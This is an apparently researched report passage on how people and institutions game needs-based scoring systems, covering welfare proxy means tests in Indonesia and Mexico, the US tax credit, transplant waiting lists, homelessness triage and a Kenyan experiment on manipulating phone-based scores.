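About six months later, interviewers asked nearly 300,000 households about all four items in a separate national survey. In provinces where the census had asked about televisions, the share of households reporting one was 1.7 percentage points lower. Only 11% of households reported owning one, so this was a fall of about 15%. A year later the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Reports of rooms, toilets and SIM cards didn't change in either year.

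Banerjee and colleagues checked whether people had stopped buying televisions, using monthly sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90% of the market. Sales in the television provinces would have had to fall by 61% to explain the survey result. They didn't fall at all, and the researchers could rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the change was therefore in what people reported. The number of active SIM cards didn't detectably change either, although those figures were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable fall.

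The last section raised the possibility that people would make themselves needier in order to qualify. In Indonesia, people evidently did not go without televisions for this reason. Hiding a television for an afternoon is much easier than going without one until the next census, three or four years later. Each question was also only one of many, so a simpler rule might not produce the same result. The charity GiveDirectly, for example, once selected households by whether they had thatched roofs, and Banerjee and colleagues think such rules may distort behaviour more.

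The experiment measured answers to a later survey that had no connection with benefits, and the agencies that select beneficiaries could not see who had given which answers. People seem to have understated their possessions because they wrongly feared a connection. The result therefore doesn't show how many families hid televisions from the census itself. The survey also covered all kinds of households, but the census had visited only about 40% of them, so the effect may have been larger among those who had answered the television question.

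The finding is also less secure than its size suggests. When the analysis controls for local conditions, the finding easily passes a statistical test that accounts for the researchers having looked at four items, but it fails that test without the controls.

Indonesia uses the same survey to measure poverty, so if the finding is right, families who hide televisions from the survey will make the country look poorer. They may also distort the next benefit formula, because governments generally use household surveys to estimate the weights in proxy means tests.

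### Lies in both directions in Mexico

When the Mexican cash programme Oportunidades expanded into cities in 2002, people had two months to come to a registration office and describe their homes. A computer calculated a poverty index from their answers. Over the following weeks, officials visited the applicants who had passed to check their answers. Martinelli estimates that the early payments were about 26% of recipient families' previous spending.

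Martinelli and Parker (2009), in *Deception and Misreporting in a Social Program*, compared the statements with what the visits found. Some of their figures for individual items appear below, as reported by Blattman in *On the Top Ten list of things I wish I'd thought of*.

| Item | Owners who denied having it | Non-owners who claimed to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 83% | – |
| Video recorder | 80% | – |
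| Satellite television | 74% | – |
| Phone | 73% | – |
| Washing machine | 53% | – |
| Toilet | – | 39% |
| Tap water | – | 32% |
| Gas stove | – | 29% |
| Concrete floor | – | 25% |
| Refrigerator | – | 12% |

Denying ownership of a car can help an applicant get the grant, but some applicants claim to have a toilet when they don't, which makes the family look less poor and may disqualify it. Martinelli and Parker attribute these false claims of ownership to embarrassment. In the model they fitted to the data, the embarrassment of lacking something rises in proportion to the share of households that own it. Few applicants would be ashamed to have no satellite television, but lacking a toilet would be embarrassing because nearly everyone around them had one.

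When benefits were larger, more applicants falsely denied owning goods and fewer falsely claimed to own them, so applicants seem to have weighed money against pride. The Wilson Center's *Mexico's Oportunidades*, a summary of a talk by Martinelli and Parker, reports that women were more likely to overstate what they had and men to understate it. People with more education overstated more often, which surprised the researchers.

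The denial rates in the table probably exaggerate how many applicants lied. Officials visited only people who had passed the first check, and admitting to a car made it harder to pass. Suppose 100 car owners had applied, of whom 50 admitted it and failed, while 50 denied it and passed. Officials would have found that every car owner they visited had lied, although only half of all the car owners did. The same selection makes false claims caused by embarrassment look less common than they were. A family that falsely claimed a toilet and a concrete floor might have failed for that reason and never been visited. Martinelli considers this the more worrying error, because a visit can correct a false claim of poverty but not a false claim of comfort that has already ruled the family out.

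A mismatch isn't always a lie, so an official who treats every mismatch as fraud will accuse innocent people. Writing for the World Bank's blog, Silverio Murillo compared what husbands and wives reported about the same households, using a poverty index based on 11 characteristics. About 10% of households counted as poor according to the wife but not the husband, and 8% according to the husband but not the wife. Those differences nearly cancel out, which looks more like confusion than gaming. Confusion is a less likely explanation for unreported cars in Mexico, because people rarely forget that they own one.

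### Self-employed Americans and the tax credit

The United States provides a cleaner test of how much checking matters, because the same payment rule applies to people whose income the authorities can verify and people whose income they mostly can't. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-paid workers an amount that rises with earnings, levels off and then falls. In 2008, a parent of two received 40 cents for each dollar earned up to about $12,000. A self-employed cleaner with two children who had made $8,000 could therefore gain an extra $1,600 in credit by reporting $12,000, which was more than the extra tax on the invented earnings.

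Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found in American tax returns that incomes clustered at the level where the Earned Income Tax Credit first reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed. Wage earners, whose employers report their pay to the tax authority, showed no such clustering. Some self-employed people may have adjusted their hours to reach that level, but Saez shows that a simple model of tax evasion can explain the pattern. Under that explanation, unlike most claimants in Colombia or Mexico, some of them would have overstated their earnings, because the credit rises with earnings for low-paid workers.

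Knowledge of the rule varied widely by area. Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, found that self-employed people often reported the income that maximised their credit in some areas and rarely did so in others. People who moved to an area where this was common became more likely to do it. Those who moved from such an area to one where it was rare did not become less likely to do it, which is what one would expect if they had learned how the credit works and remembered.

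### Why some rules provoke more gaming

These programmes differed in too many ways for a comparison between countries to isolate a single cause. Comparisons within each country are more informative, and they suggest that knowing what counts has a different effect from knowing the exact rule. Indonesians who had only a list of questions under-reported televisions, the item that looked most like a luxury. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that, if the question had counted, denying a television would have raised the chance of benefits by 12 percentage points for many owners, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Households couldn't have known these numbers, but they correctly guessed which item mattered most. In Colombia, people began to place scores just under the eligibility threshold only after they had the formula.

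*Program participation under means-testing and self-selection targeting methods* examines a programme that combined applications with official selection. It attributes most of the under-coverage of eligible households to their not knowing about the programme and to tight budgets in poor areas. Ineligible households often knew about the programme, applied and got in. The study concludes that such programmes need to be better known among poor people who live outside poor areas. With wider publicity, however, more people could also learn what to hide in order to qualify.

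How well checks work seems to depend mostly on the item being checked. Indonesian interviewers usually walk through the house, so they can count rooms and see the toilet, but people can hide a television under a cloth or a phone in a pocket. Even for cars, a later check doesn't deter everyone: Mexican applicants denied owning them although the programme sent officials to their homes. Pei (2015) also points out in *Eligibility Recertification and Dynamic Opt-in Incentives in Income-tested Social Programs* that most programmes that test income don't monitor it constantly. A recipient could therefore drop evening shifts before a yearly check and take them back afterwards.

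An intermediary can misreport on a much larger scale than a household can. A household that lies has to invent a story, remember it and tell it to an interviewer. An official who has found one set of answers that produces a score of 31 can enter it 45,000 times. In the terms used earlier, faking then has economies of scale, because falsifying each person's record takes almost no effort. New York's teachers, who pushed pupils' exam scores over the pass mark, were in a similar position. Camacho and Conover find somewhat less bunching in municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers, which suggests that public scrutiny deters some officials, but both effects are small.

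Shame can deter gaming, but unevenly. In *Stigma in Welfare Programs*, Celhay, Meyer and Mittag (2025) studied a related kind of misreporting, in which people who receive benefits deny it to survey interviewers. They found that this was less common where more people in the recipient's local network also received benefits, and they present evidence against explanations other than stigma. This fits the Mexican pattern, in which people felt most embarrassed about lacking what everyone else had. If shame works the same way in benefit applications, a poor family with better-off neighbours may be the most reluctant to admit how little it has.

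Lacking a toilet is useful evidence of poverty for someone designing a formula because few people lack one, but people are ashamed to admit it for the same reason. Martinelli suggests estimating the weights from applicants' own answers, so that the formula accounts for predictable errors in both directions. That would help only as long as the errors stayed the same, and the previous section gives good reasons to expect people to change their answers in response to the new weights.

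### What a bunching test misses

A bunching test needs only the scores, and it can reveal cheating without identifying individual cheaters. But it detects only gaming that puts scores near the cutoff. The 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31, for example, did not add to the bunching just below the cutoff of 47. A local official handing out fake scores could choose any value below the cutoff, and a cautious one might well avoid scores like 46.9 because they look suspicious.

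A bunching test would also miss a small lie that everybody told. If every family in a town took five points off its score, the distribution would shift left and remain smooth. With 3% of families at each score near the cutoff, about 15% of the town would become eligible.

A secret formula has a similar effect, because nobody can aim for a cutoff they don't know. If a government hides its formula and the pile of scores near the cutoff disappears, officials may have stopped fine-tuning scores while families still hide televisions. Under a rule like the heating fund's, where the chance of a grant rises gradually, there is no single point where scores would pile up. Poor families who overstate what they own don't form a pile either, because they drop out of a programme quietly, one by one.

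When the test does find a pile, it can't show who created it or whether anyone falsified anything. Camacho and Conover needed the copied answers to implicate officials, and Saez needed wage earners for comparison. A pile also makes it harder to measure whether a programme works. Researchers often compare people just below a cutoff with people just above it, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. If well-connected families have moved below the line, any later difference in health might reflect their connections rather than the insurance.

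To find gaming away from the cutoff, researchers can compare programme scores with scores from a survey whose answers don't affect anyone's benefits. Camacho and Conover did this for Colombia and found that by 2003 the programme's scores were far lower than the survey's. But Indonesians under-reported the televisions they owned even in such a survey. If Colombians did the same in 2003, nine years after the scoring began, the survey made them look poorer than they were, and the comparison understates the manipulation.

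## Manipulation in medical and homelessness triage

When a Colombian official lowered a family's poverty score, the cost fell on a health budget, and nobody could say which other family lost out. In triage, which ranks people by how urgently they need help, the loss to others is more direct. If one patient moves up the waiting list for a liver, every patient they pass waits longer, and some may die waiting.

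Organ waiting lists also provide unusually good evidence. A national register in the United States holds liver transplant patients' blood test results and treatments, so researchers can compare how urgent a hospital made a case look with those results. The hospital acts as an intermediary, supplying this information on the patient's behalf.

### How a liver score works

Since 2002, the United States has ranked most liver patients by their MELD score, which combines three blood tests. Bilirubin is a pigment that a healthy liver clears from the blood, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The original formula was

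MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A higher score means a greater risk of dying without a transplant. A patient with a bilirubin of 3, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 scores about 17.

Hospitals can't easily change blood test results, but they control some of the information submitted with them. Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which makes failing kidneys look healthier. To correct for this, the formula sets creatinine to its maximum of 4 for anyone who has had dialysis at least twice in the past week. If the hospital reports this dialysis for the patient above, the score rises from 17 to 28, whether or not the dialysis took place. Hospitals can also request extra points for conditions that the blood tests miss, such as liver cancer.

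### Intensive care as a way up the list

Before March 2002, American patients in intensive care had priority for liver transplants over everyone outside it, regardless of how sick they were. *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* describes several ways transplant centres could exploit these rules. They could list patients years early to build up waiting time, or exaggerate the amount of fluid in a patient's abdomen, which doctors had to judge subjectively unless they operated. Admission to intensive care raised a patient's priority more than either.

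The best-known allegations came from Chicago, where several centres competed for livers. According to newspaper reports, some of the University of Illinois's intensive-care patients spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when news came of a suitable liver. Authorities accused three Chicago hospitals of falsely reporting patients as critically ill. The hospitals denied wrongdoing but paid penalties, as OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority* recounts. (OPTN, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, runs the American waiting lists.)

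Snyder tested whether this went beyond a few hospitals by comparing the year before the 2002 reform with the year after. The reform removed intensive care from the ranking, so centres no longer gained priority by using it. Most livers stayed within one of 50 local areas, 23 of which had only one transplant centre.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients in intensive care, areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% |
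| Recipients in intensive care, areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, one centre | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Average MELD score of those in intensive care, several centres | 26.0 | 31.3 |

Intensive-care use fell by nearly half where centres competed, although liver recipients as a whole were becoming sicker. Each additional centre in an area was associated with a fall 3.6 percentage points larger. Intensive-care patients in competitive areas had lower MELD scores before the reform, which is evidence against the explanation that those areas simply had sicker patients. Snyder doesn't claim that competition caused the gaming, because cities with several transplant centres may differ from other places in ways the data don't capture.

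Heart transplants showed a similar pattern. Snyder summarises a study by Scanlon and colleagues, who found that in the three years before 1999, patients in areas with more heart transplant centres were more likely to be in the most urgent category when they received a heart. The association disappeared after the rules for that category became less subjective.

The gaming seems to have had little effect on who got livers. If centres had been pushing healthier patients past sicker ones, the reform should have raised the average MELD score of recipients most in the competitive areas. Snyder found no such effect. His estimates rule out an increase of more than about 0.66 points for each additional centre, which he equates to a 0.3% improvement in one-year survival. His explanation is that every centre used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up, so their efforts cancelled out. The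 ranking stays the same whenever everyone exaggerates equally, but the gaming still used up intensive-care beds. Some patients could also have lost livers to equally sick patients at less scrupulous centres, which would not have changed the average score.

McMichael (2022), in *Stealing Organs?*, studied everyone on the American liver transplant waiting list between 2002 and 2017. Each patient had a laboratory MELD score, based only on blood tests, and an allocation score, which a transplant centre's actions could raise. McMichael concludes from changes in the gap between the two scores that transplant professionals "routinely manipulated" priority, most often in areas that wanted livers shared nationally. He uses this finding to argue for keeping livers local. The gap is an imperfect measure of manipulation, because a patient with liver cancer can have a large gap for good medical reasons.

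### The German scandal

Germany adopted MELD in December 2006. In summer 2012, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* exposed doctors who falsified data to favour their own patients. *Impact of gender and professional education on attitudes towards financial incentives* reports that a medical commission found breaches of the law in liver programmes in Göttingen, Münster, Leipzig and Munich. Some of the false records listed dialysis that patients never received.

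Perez-Richet and Skreta list lost donations among the social costs of falsification, with Germany as their example. If the public stops trusting the waiting list, there may be fewer organs for everyone on it. OPTN, citing a 2013 article by Shaw, puts the fall in German donation after the scandal at 20 to 40%. According to *Effectiveness of Organ Donation Information Campaigns in Germany*, the country had 1,046 deceased donors in 2012, 12.8% fewer than in 2011, and 876 in 2013. The 2013 figure is about 27% lower than the 2011 figure.

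It is much less certain how much of the fall the scandal caused. In *Organ shortage, patient survival and waiting list mortality*, Ritschl describes a donation rate that stayed at around 14 per million people until 2011 and then dropped to 10.4 by 2015, which fits the scandal well. But *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival and Waiting List* dates the decline from 2010, when the rate was 15.5, two years too early for the scandal to have started it.

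Germans did not obviously turn against donation either. *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals* notes that public support remained high and that the number of donor card holders had almost doubled in a decade. Hospitals may have been the bigger problem. The number of potential donors rose by 13.9% between 2010 and 2015 while actual donations fell by 32.3%, and *Automated screening for clinically ascertained loss of cerebral functions* attributes much of the shortage to hospitals failing to identify potential donors. The scandal should not be blamed for the whole 20 to 40%, but it could still have contributed, since telling a survey that you support donation is easier than agreeing to it at a relative's bedside, and some staff may have become reluctant to ask.

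### Balloon pumps and heart transplants

Liver transplant scores are based mainly on blood tests, but the American heart transplant list has ranked patients more by the treatment they receive, on the assumption that sicker patients receive more intensive care. A doctor can therefore raise a patient's priority by treating them more aggressively, without writing anything false.

Manipulating transplant priority can injure the patient. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) describes catheters placed in the artery to the lungs, which can cause serious complications. Their use rose quickly once it counted towards priority. Some patients' blood vessels were then too damaged for further catheters, and this became a major reason for requesting special priority. Much of OPTN's account draws on editorials by transplant doctors, and OPTN wrote in 2018 that nobody had measured how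 common such manipulation was.

The evidence improved after October 2018, when the heart transplant list went from three levels of urgency to six, as *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers After the New Adult Heart Allocation* (Parker, Chung and colleagues) explains. Patients with an intra-aortic balloon pump went into the second level. The pump is a balloon on a catheter that inflates and deflates inside the main artery to help the heart. According to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), commenters warned during consultations in 2016 that hospitals would use the pump to gain priority, since it is easier to insert than other devices. The committee later checked the data, found that patients with pumps died at about the same rate as others in the second level, and kept them there with stricter criteria.

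The share of patients who had a balloon pump when they received a heart rose from 13% before the change to nearly 40% afterwards. The waiting-list death rate for patients with pumps moved closer to the rate for patients in the third level. A pump had been a reasonable sign that a patient was in danger, but it became a weaker one once having a pump got patients a heart sooner. In one study that Carmack cites, patients in the second level waited a median of six days.

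Part of the jump from 13% to 40% could have happened even if no doctor had changed anything, because if patients with pumps get hearts sooner, they will make up more of the recipients. Research by Varshney and colleagues, summarised by Physician's Weekly, avoids this problem by comparing hospital admissions. At transplant centres, patients with heart failure and shock had about 2.2 times the odds of receiving temporary mechanical heart support after the change as before it. In cardiac units elsewhere, which had no waiting list to respond to, the share of patients receiving this support stayed at 24%. The samples were small, and the true odds at transplant centres could have risen by as little as 13% or more than quadrupled.

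Doctors may have used more balloon pumps without being more dishonest. A balloon pump is an effective treatment for shock, and the old rules had encouraged other treatments, such as drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. Some doctors were probably replacing one rewarded treatment with another. The new system also had benefits. *Analysis of the revised heart allocation policy* found fewer deaths on the waiting list after 2018 and no clear change in risk-adjusted survival six months after transplant.

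The heart committee responded by requiring hospitals to show that drugs had failed before a pump could qualify a patient for the second level, except in emergencies. It considered moving all patients with pumps down a level, but this would have penalised those for whom a pump was the right treatment. It also applied the requirement to similar catheter devices so that hospitals wouldn't switch to those. It exempted surgically implanted devices because the operation was too invasive for anyone to choose it just to gain priority, which in this report's terms is a high falsification cost. The board approved the change in December 2023, according to OPTN's *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), the policy notice that followed Carmack's briefing.

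Carmack reports that between 65% and 83% of the 2,206 earlier balloon pump listings would have failed the new test. This range is not an estimate of how many were manipulated, because hospitals had no reason to try drugs first, or to record that they had, when the rules didn't require it.

### Why a hospital with more patients may game less

Snyder found that gaming was more common where more centres competed. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer (2025) offer an explanation in *Rationing through Classification*. In their model, high-risk patients benefit from intensive treatment while they wait for an organ, and low-risk patients are better off without it. The planner can see who receives treatment but not who is high-risk. It reserves a share of the organs, called the ration, for treated patients and the rest for untreated patients, then draws lots within each group.

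For example, 100 patients need a liver and 30 livers are available. Forty patients are high-risk and 60 are low-risk. Welfare is measured from 0 to 100, and anyone who gets a liver reaches 100. Without a liver, a low-risk patient's welfare is 40 if untreated and 30 if treated, while a high-risk patient's welfare is 0 if untreated and 20 if treated.

Suppose the planner reserves 57% of livers for treated patients, and at first only high-risk patients receive treatment. A treated patient then has a 43% chance of a liver, and an untreated patient has a 21% chance. A doctor who looks after a single low-risk patient will order treatment, because it raises that patient's expected welfare from about 53 to 60.

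Suppose three hospitals each look after a third of the patients. If one of them treats an additional low-risk patient, that patient still gains about 7. But the patient now competes with the hospital's own high-risk patients, who together lose about 11. The hospital's other low-risk patients face slightly less competition and gain about 4. The gains and losses cancel out, so the hospital has no reason to order the treatment.

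The planner can therefore give more priority to treated patients when a few hospitals make the decisions. The table applies the paper's formula to this example and shows the largest ration that doesn't lead anyone to treat low-risk patients.

| Who decides on treatment | Largest ration | Chance of a liver if treated | Chance if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hospitals | 57% | 43% | 21% |
| Ten hospitals | 50% | 38% | 25% |
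| Each patient separately | 48% | 36% | 26% |

As long as hospitals treat high-risk patients first, this ration is also the best one, much like the falsification-proof rules for the heating fund. A larger ration draws so many low-risk patients into treatment that fewer livers reach high-risk patients. Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer prove that in these cases the best achievable welfare falls as the number of hospitals rises.

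Real lists often give treated patients either complete priority or none, as the American liver list did for patients in intensive care. In the model, complete priority comes closer to the ideal when unnecessary treatment does more harm and organs are scarcer. This supports the heart committee's decision to treat surgical devices differently from balloon pumps.

With only a few hospitals, the model can also produce what Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer call "inversion", in which hospitals treat their low-risk patients and leave some or all of their high-risk patients untreated. If competitors treat so many patients that the treated group is crowded, a hospital may do better by leaving its high-risk patients in the less crowded untreated group and treating its low-risk patients so that they don't compete with them. In computer searches of the model, this happened when organs were fairly plentiful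 and unnecessary treatment did little harm. In some of these cases, inversion was the best outcome available. But treatment reveals little about need when it does patients almost no harm, so a planner would have little reason to use it for ranking.

The argument assumes that hospitals care about the welfare of all their patients. A hospital that only wants to perform more transplants gains less from protecting its high-risk patients, and Muñoz-Rodriguez and Schummer note that this makes it harder to keep low-risk patients out of treatment. The model also leaves out other things that competition might improve, such as the quality of surgery, so it isn't a case for merging hospitals.

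### When triage depends on what people say

Emergency departments have less objective evidence of need than transplant programs do. A nurse can measure a patient's pulse and blood pressure but has to ask about pain. Telephone triage and online symptom checkers rely almost entirely on self-reports. A caller who knows that chest pain brings an ambulance faster than back pain can report chest pain. Someone using a symptom checker can often change their answers without penalty until it recommends urgent care, and so learn which symptoms to report.

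Staff who suspect that patients exaggerate are easy to find, but their stories cannot establish how common exaggeration is. The rate is hard to measure. Snyder could compare intensive-care use with blood tests, but no blood test shows how much pain someone is in. If a caller reports chest pain and turns out to have indigestion, the caller may have lied or may have been frightened, and the diagnosis is the same either way.

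A nurse might privately subtract two points from every pain score to allow for exaggeration. But some patients understate their pain because they don't want to be a nuisance or are afraid of the bill, and the nurse's correction would push them even further down the queue.

Many communities in the United States ranked homeless people for housing with a short questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, which gave people reasons both to exaggerate and to conceal their needs. The second version scored single adults from 0 to 17, and a score of 8 or more suggested that someone might need permanent housing with support. It asked about hospital visits, violence, drug use and risky behaviour such as exchanging sex for money. Reporting these things could raise a person's score, but it also meant telling a stranger something shameful or illegal. A mother might also worry that she would lose custody of her children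 if she answered honestly.

Suppose two people would each score 10 if they answered fully. The first has a caseworker who explains that a night in an emergency room counts even if the doctors found nothing wrong, so this person reports everything and scores 10. The second doesn't trust the interviewer, leaves out an assault, a drug habit and other problems, and scores 6. Only the second falls below the threshold, and a check for false claims of hardship would not detect the omissions.

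Das mentions reports of people lying about themselves to get better scores in Los Angeles homelessness services. The evidence on coaching and concealment comes mainly from interviews with clients and staff. Interviews can show that both happen and why, but not whether exaggeration or concealment distorts the ranking more.

Communities had other reasons to doubt the scores. Brown, Cummings and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool*, found weak agreement between repeated assessments of the same people, and the scores did not predict who would return to homeless services. People forget things, interviewers ask questions differently and circumstances change, so inconsistent scores don't prove that anyone was gaming the questionnaire. But even if everyone is honest, a ranking that depends on the day of the interview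 is a poor way to allocate housing. A 2019 analysis by the consultancy C4 Innovations also found that people of colour tended to score lower than white people, which could reflect less trust in interviewers, poorly chosen questions, or both.

In December 2020, OrgCode, the consultancy that had helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced that it would begin phasing out the tool. No single tool replaced it, and some communities wrote their own questionnaires. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had already switched that year to a model that uses county records to predict whether someone will go to jail, need inpatient mental health care or make frequent emergency visits. Coached answers don't affect those records. But the records cover only needs that bring people into contact with public services, so someone who avoids hospitals out of fear can look safer than they are. People with too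 little history in the records get a separate assessment based on questions.

### Correcting a bad score

A doctor who exaggerates a patient's illness may believe the score is wrong, and may be right, because three blood tests can't measure everything that makes liver disease dangerous. Snyder also points out that giving livers to healthier patients might sometimes do more good. Surgeons have observed that patients who have stopped working by the time of their transplant often don't go back, so an earlier operation might preserve more of a patient's normal life. Snyder therefore considers the overall effect of gaming on welfare ambiguous.

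A doctor who exaggerates a patient's need sees who benefits but never learns who loses out, which is why OPTN calls that person a "statistical victim". A surgeon may have good evidence that the score understates one patient's need, but she cannot know whether it understates the next patient's need by even more. If she exaggerates only because other hospitals do, she may be restoring her patient's rightful place, but she is also giving every other hospital the same excuse.

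OPTN acknowledges that a doctor's duty to her own patient is very strong, and does not expect her to weigh it against strangers' interests while treating that patient. It places more trust in safeguards that apply to everyone. It also says that if doctors escalated treatment to gain priority, they would have to tell patients about the risks, including the harm to others, and obtain their consent.

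Hospitals can instead openly request an exception, so that other doctors can judge whether the score is wrong. Exceptions have become routine on the American heart transplant list. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, found that hospitals requested them for 11,508 of the 30,369 adults who joined the list between October 2018 and May 2025. Review boards approved 97% of requests. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* offers some support for the boards' decisions. Patients with exceptions in the top two urgency levels died less often while waiting than others in those levels, but much more often than patients in the levels below, so no other level would have suited them better.

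However, the review often comes too late to protect other patients. Patients move up the list as soon as the hospital applies, and the application takes a median of three days to reach the board. Ahn and colleagues found that 26% of patients with requests received a heart before then, including 174 whose requests the board later rejected. The researchers could reconstruct the list for 163 of these 174 transplants, and counted 11,374 other candidates who could have had an earlier offer. Each heart could have gone to only one candidate, so at most 163 people missed out on one of these hearts. But within six weeks, 163 of the candidates who had been passed over had died or become too sick for a transplant.

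Hospitals also differ greatly in how often they request exceptions. At the median centre, about 26% of candidates had a request, but the share ranged from 0% to 100% across centres. Patients with the same disease and the same misleading score can therefore have very different chances of getting it corrected, depending on where they are treated.

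## A field test of gaming passive phone data in Kenya

Coaching can change what a homeless person tells an interviewer, but not last year's hospital records. Phones also log calls, texts and movements without relying on what people say, but people can still manipulate these data. Anyone who knows that calls affect who gets aid can make more of them.

In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from an app that scores applicants on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recount a news report about a fraudster who spent months testing one lender with 30 SIM cards. He worked out what the algorithm rewarded, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. They ran an experiment to find out whether ordinary phone owners also game such systems, and whether a scoring rule can account for such gaming in advance.

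### Paying people to use their phones differently

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, and recruited 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant answered a survey that covered income and included a short reasoning test, then installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and recorded calls, texts, app use, battery level, location and wifi connections. The researchers used these records to calculate more than 1,000 signals, such as the number of texts a person sent after 6pm. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid participants small sums every week instead.

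Each Wednesday, participants received a new "challenge" that ran until the following Tuesday. In control weeks, they earned the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could measure their normal phone use. In other weeks, they earned money for a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. A few challenges deducted money for each action instead.

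The last eight weeks, which ran into January 2020, imitated a real scoring system. A participant might be offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed from their phone use that they were a high earner. Other challenges rewarded people for looking intelligent, married or good with technology. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see what different phone use would earn. In one example from the online appendix to the published version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment started at 200 shillings, fell by 1 for every 10 texts sent and by another 1 for every 10 evening texts, and rose by 5 for every 10 calls made. Once participants had seen a formula for a characteristic, they never received a challenge with a hidden formula for it.

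### Which signals people changed

The researchers used the single-behaviour challenges to estimate a falsification cost for each signal. Dividing the payment per action by this cost gives the number of extra actions a typical person takes in a week.

| Signal | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
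| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are cheap to send, but a participant can receive a call only if someone else makes it. The number of texts received was nearly as easy to change as the number sent, perhaps because friends will send a text when asked. Totals were easier to change than complex statistics, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day. Participants hardly responded to payments for spending more time near the study's office.

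A signal could be both informative and easy to fake. Average battery level was one of the better predictors of participants' characteristics, but anyone can raise it by leaving the phone plugged in.

Many of these estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, paying one cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, but with a standard error of 16. The highest cost estimates are even less certain. When the researchers re-estimated the costs after the experiment, the cost of lengthening the average evening call rose from 19 to almost 20,000, while the costs for texts barely changed. The experiment therefore shows which signals people will change for a few cents, but not how hard the others would be to change if more money were at stake.

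Paying for one behaviour sometimes affected another. For each cent that the app offered per missed incoming call, participants sent about four more texts, perhaps asking friends to ring them. The researchers couldn't measure most of these side effects precisely, so they left them out of the final model.

Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th. People who described their technical skills as advanced had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the variation came from differences the researchers couldn't observe.

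### Choosing weights that allow for gaming

Suppose a rule pays w for each unit of a signal, and changing the signal by d units costs a person ½cd², where c is the falsification cost, so each further unit is harder to fake than the last. The person's net gain, wd − ½cd², is highest when d = w/c. Changing the signal by that amount raises the payment by w²/c, so doubling the weight on a signal quadruples the extra payment a person can get by gaming it.

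As in Frankel and Kartik's model, these increases make payments less accurate only because people's costs differ. The strategy-robust rule allows for the differences by choosing its weights and its fixed payment α to minimise the average of

(y − α − Σ wₖ(xₖ + wₖ/cₖ))²,

where y is the payment a person should get, xₖ is the natural value of signal k, and cₖ is that person's cost of changing it. A standard rule does the same calculation without the wₖ/cₖ term, as if nobody would respond.

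Suppose an agency bases payments on texting and calling, which are unrelated to each other and measured in standard deviations. Before anyone games the rule, the right payment rises by exactly $3 for each unit of texting and $2 for each unit of calling. Half the people never game the rule, and the other half have a falsification cost of 1 for texting and 10 for calling.

With weights of $3 on texting and $2 on calling, gamers add 3 units of texting and 0.2 of calling, which raises their payments by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.2 = $9.40. If the agency cuts everyone's payment by $4.70 to balance its budget, it overpays every gamer by $4.70 and underpays everyone else by the same amount.

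The strategy-robust weights are about $1.40 per unit of texting and $1.80 per unit of calling. With these weights, gamers add 1.4 units of texting and 0.18 of calling, which raises their payments by only $2.28. The lower weights make less use of real differences between people, but the overall error is much smaller. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

| Rule | Weight on texting | Weight on calling | Typical error |
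|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.00 | $2.00 | $4.70 |
| Pay everyone the same | 0 | 0 | $3.61 |
| Ignore texting | 0 | $1.96 | $3.01 |
| Strategy-robust | $1.40 | $1.80 | $1.98 |

Texting was the better predictor before anyone gamed the rule, but it receives the smaller weight. The standard rule does worse than paying everyone the same amount.

The example assumes that people's ability to game the rule is unrelated to what they should receive. Björkegren and colleagues also simulate cases where the two are related. Gaming reduced the standard rule's average squared error from 24.6 to 20.5 when the people who should receive most found gaming easiest, but the error rose to 80.1 when they found it hardest. An aid programme is more likely to face the second case if its poorest applicants have little phone credit to spare for extra calls and texts.

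In Kenya, the standard rule for income added 0.63 shillings for each call made and 0.07 for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 for each text sent. The strategy-robust rule lowered the amount added for each call to 0.54 and the amount subtracted for each text sent to 0.11. Instead of counting texts received, it subtracted 0.12 for each evening text, sent or received. The researchers limited both rules to three signals, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen.

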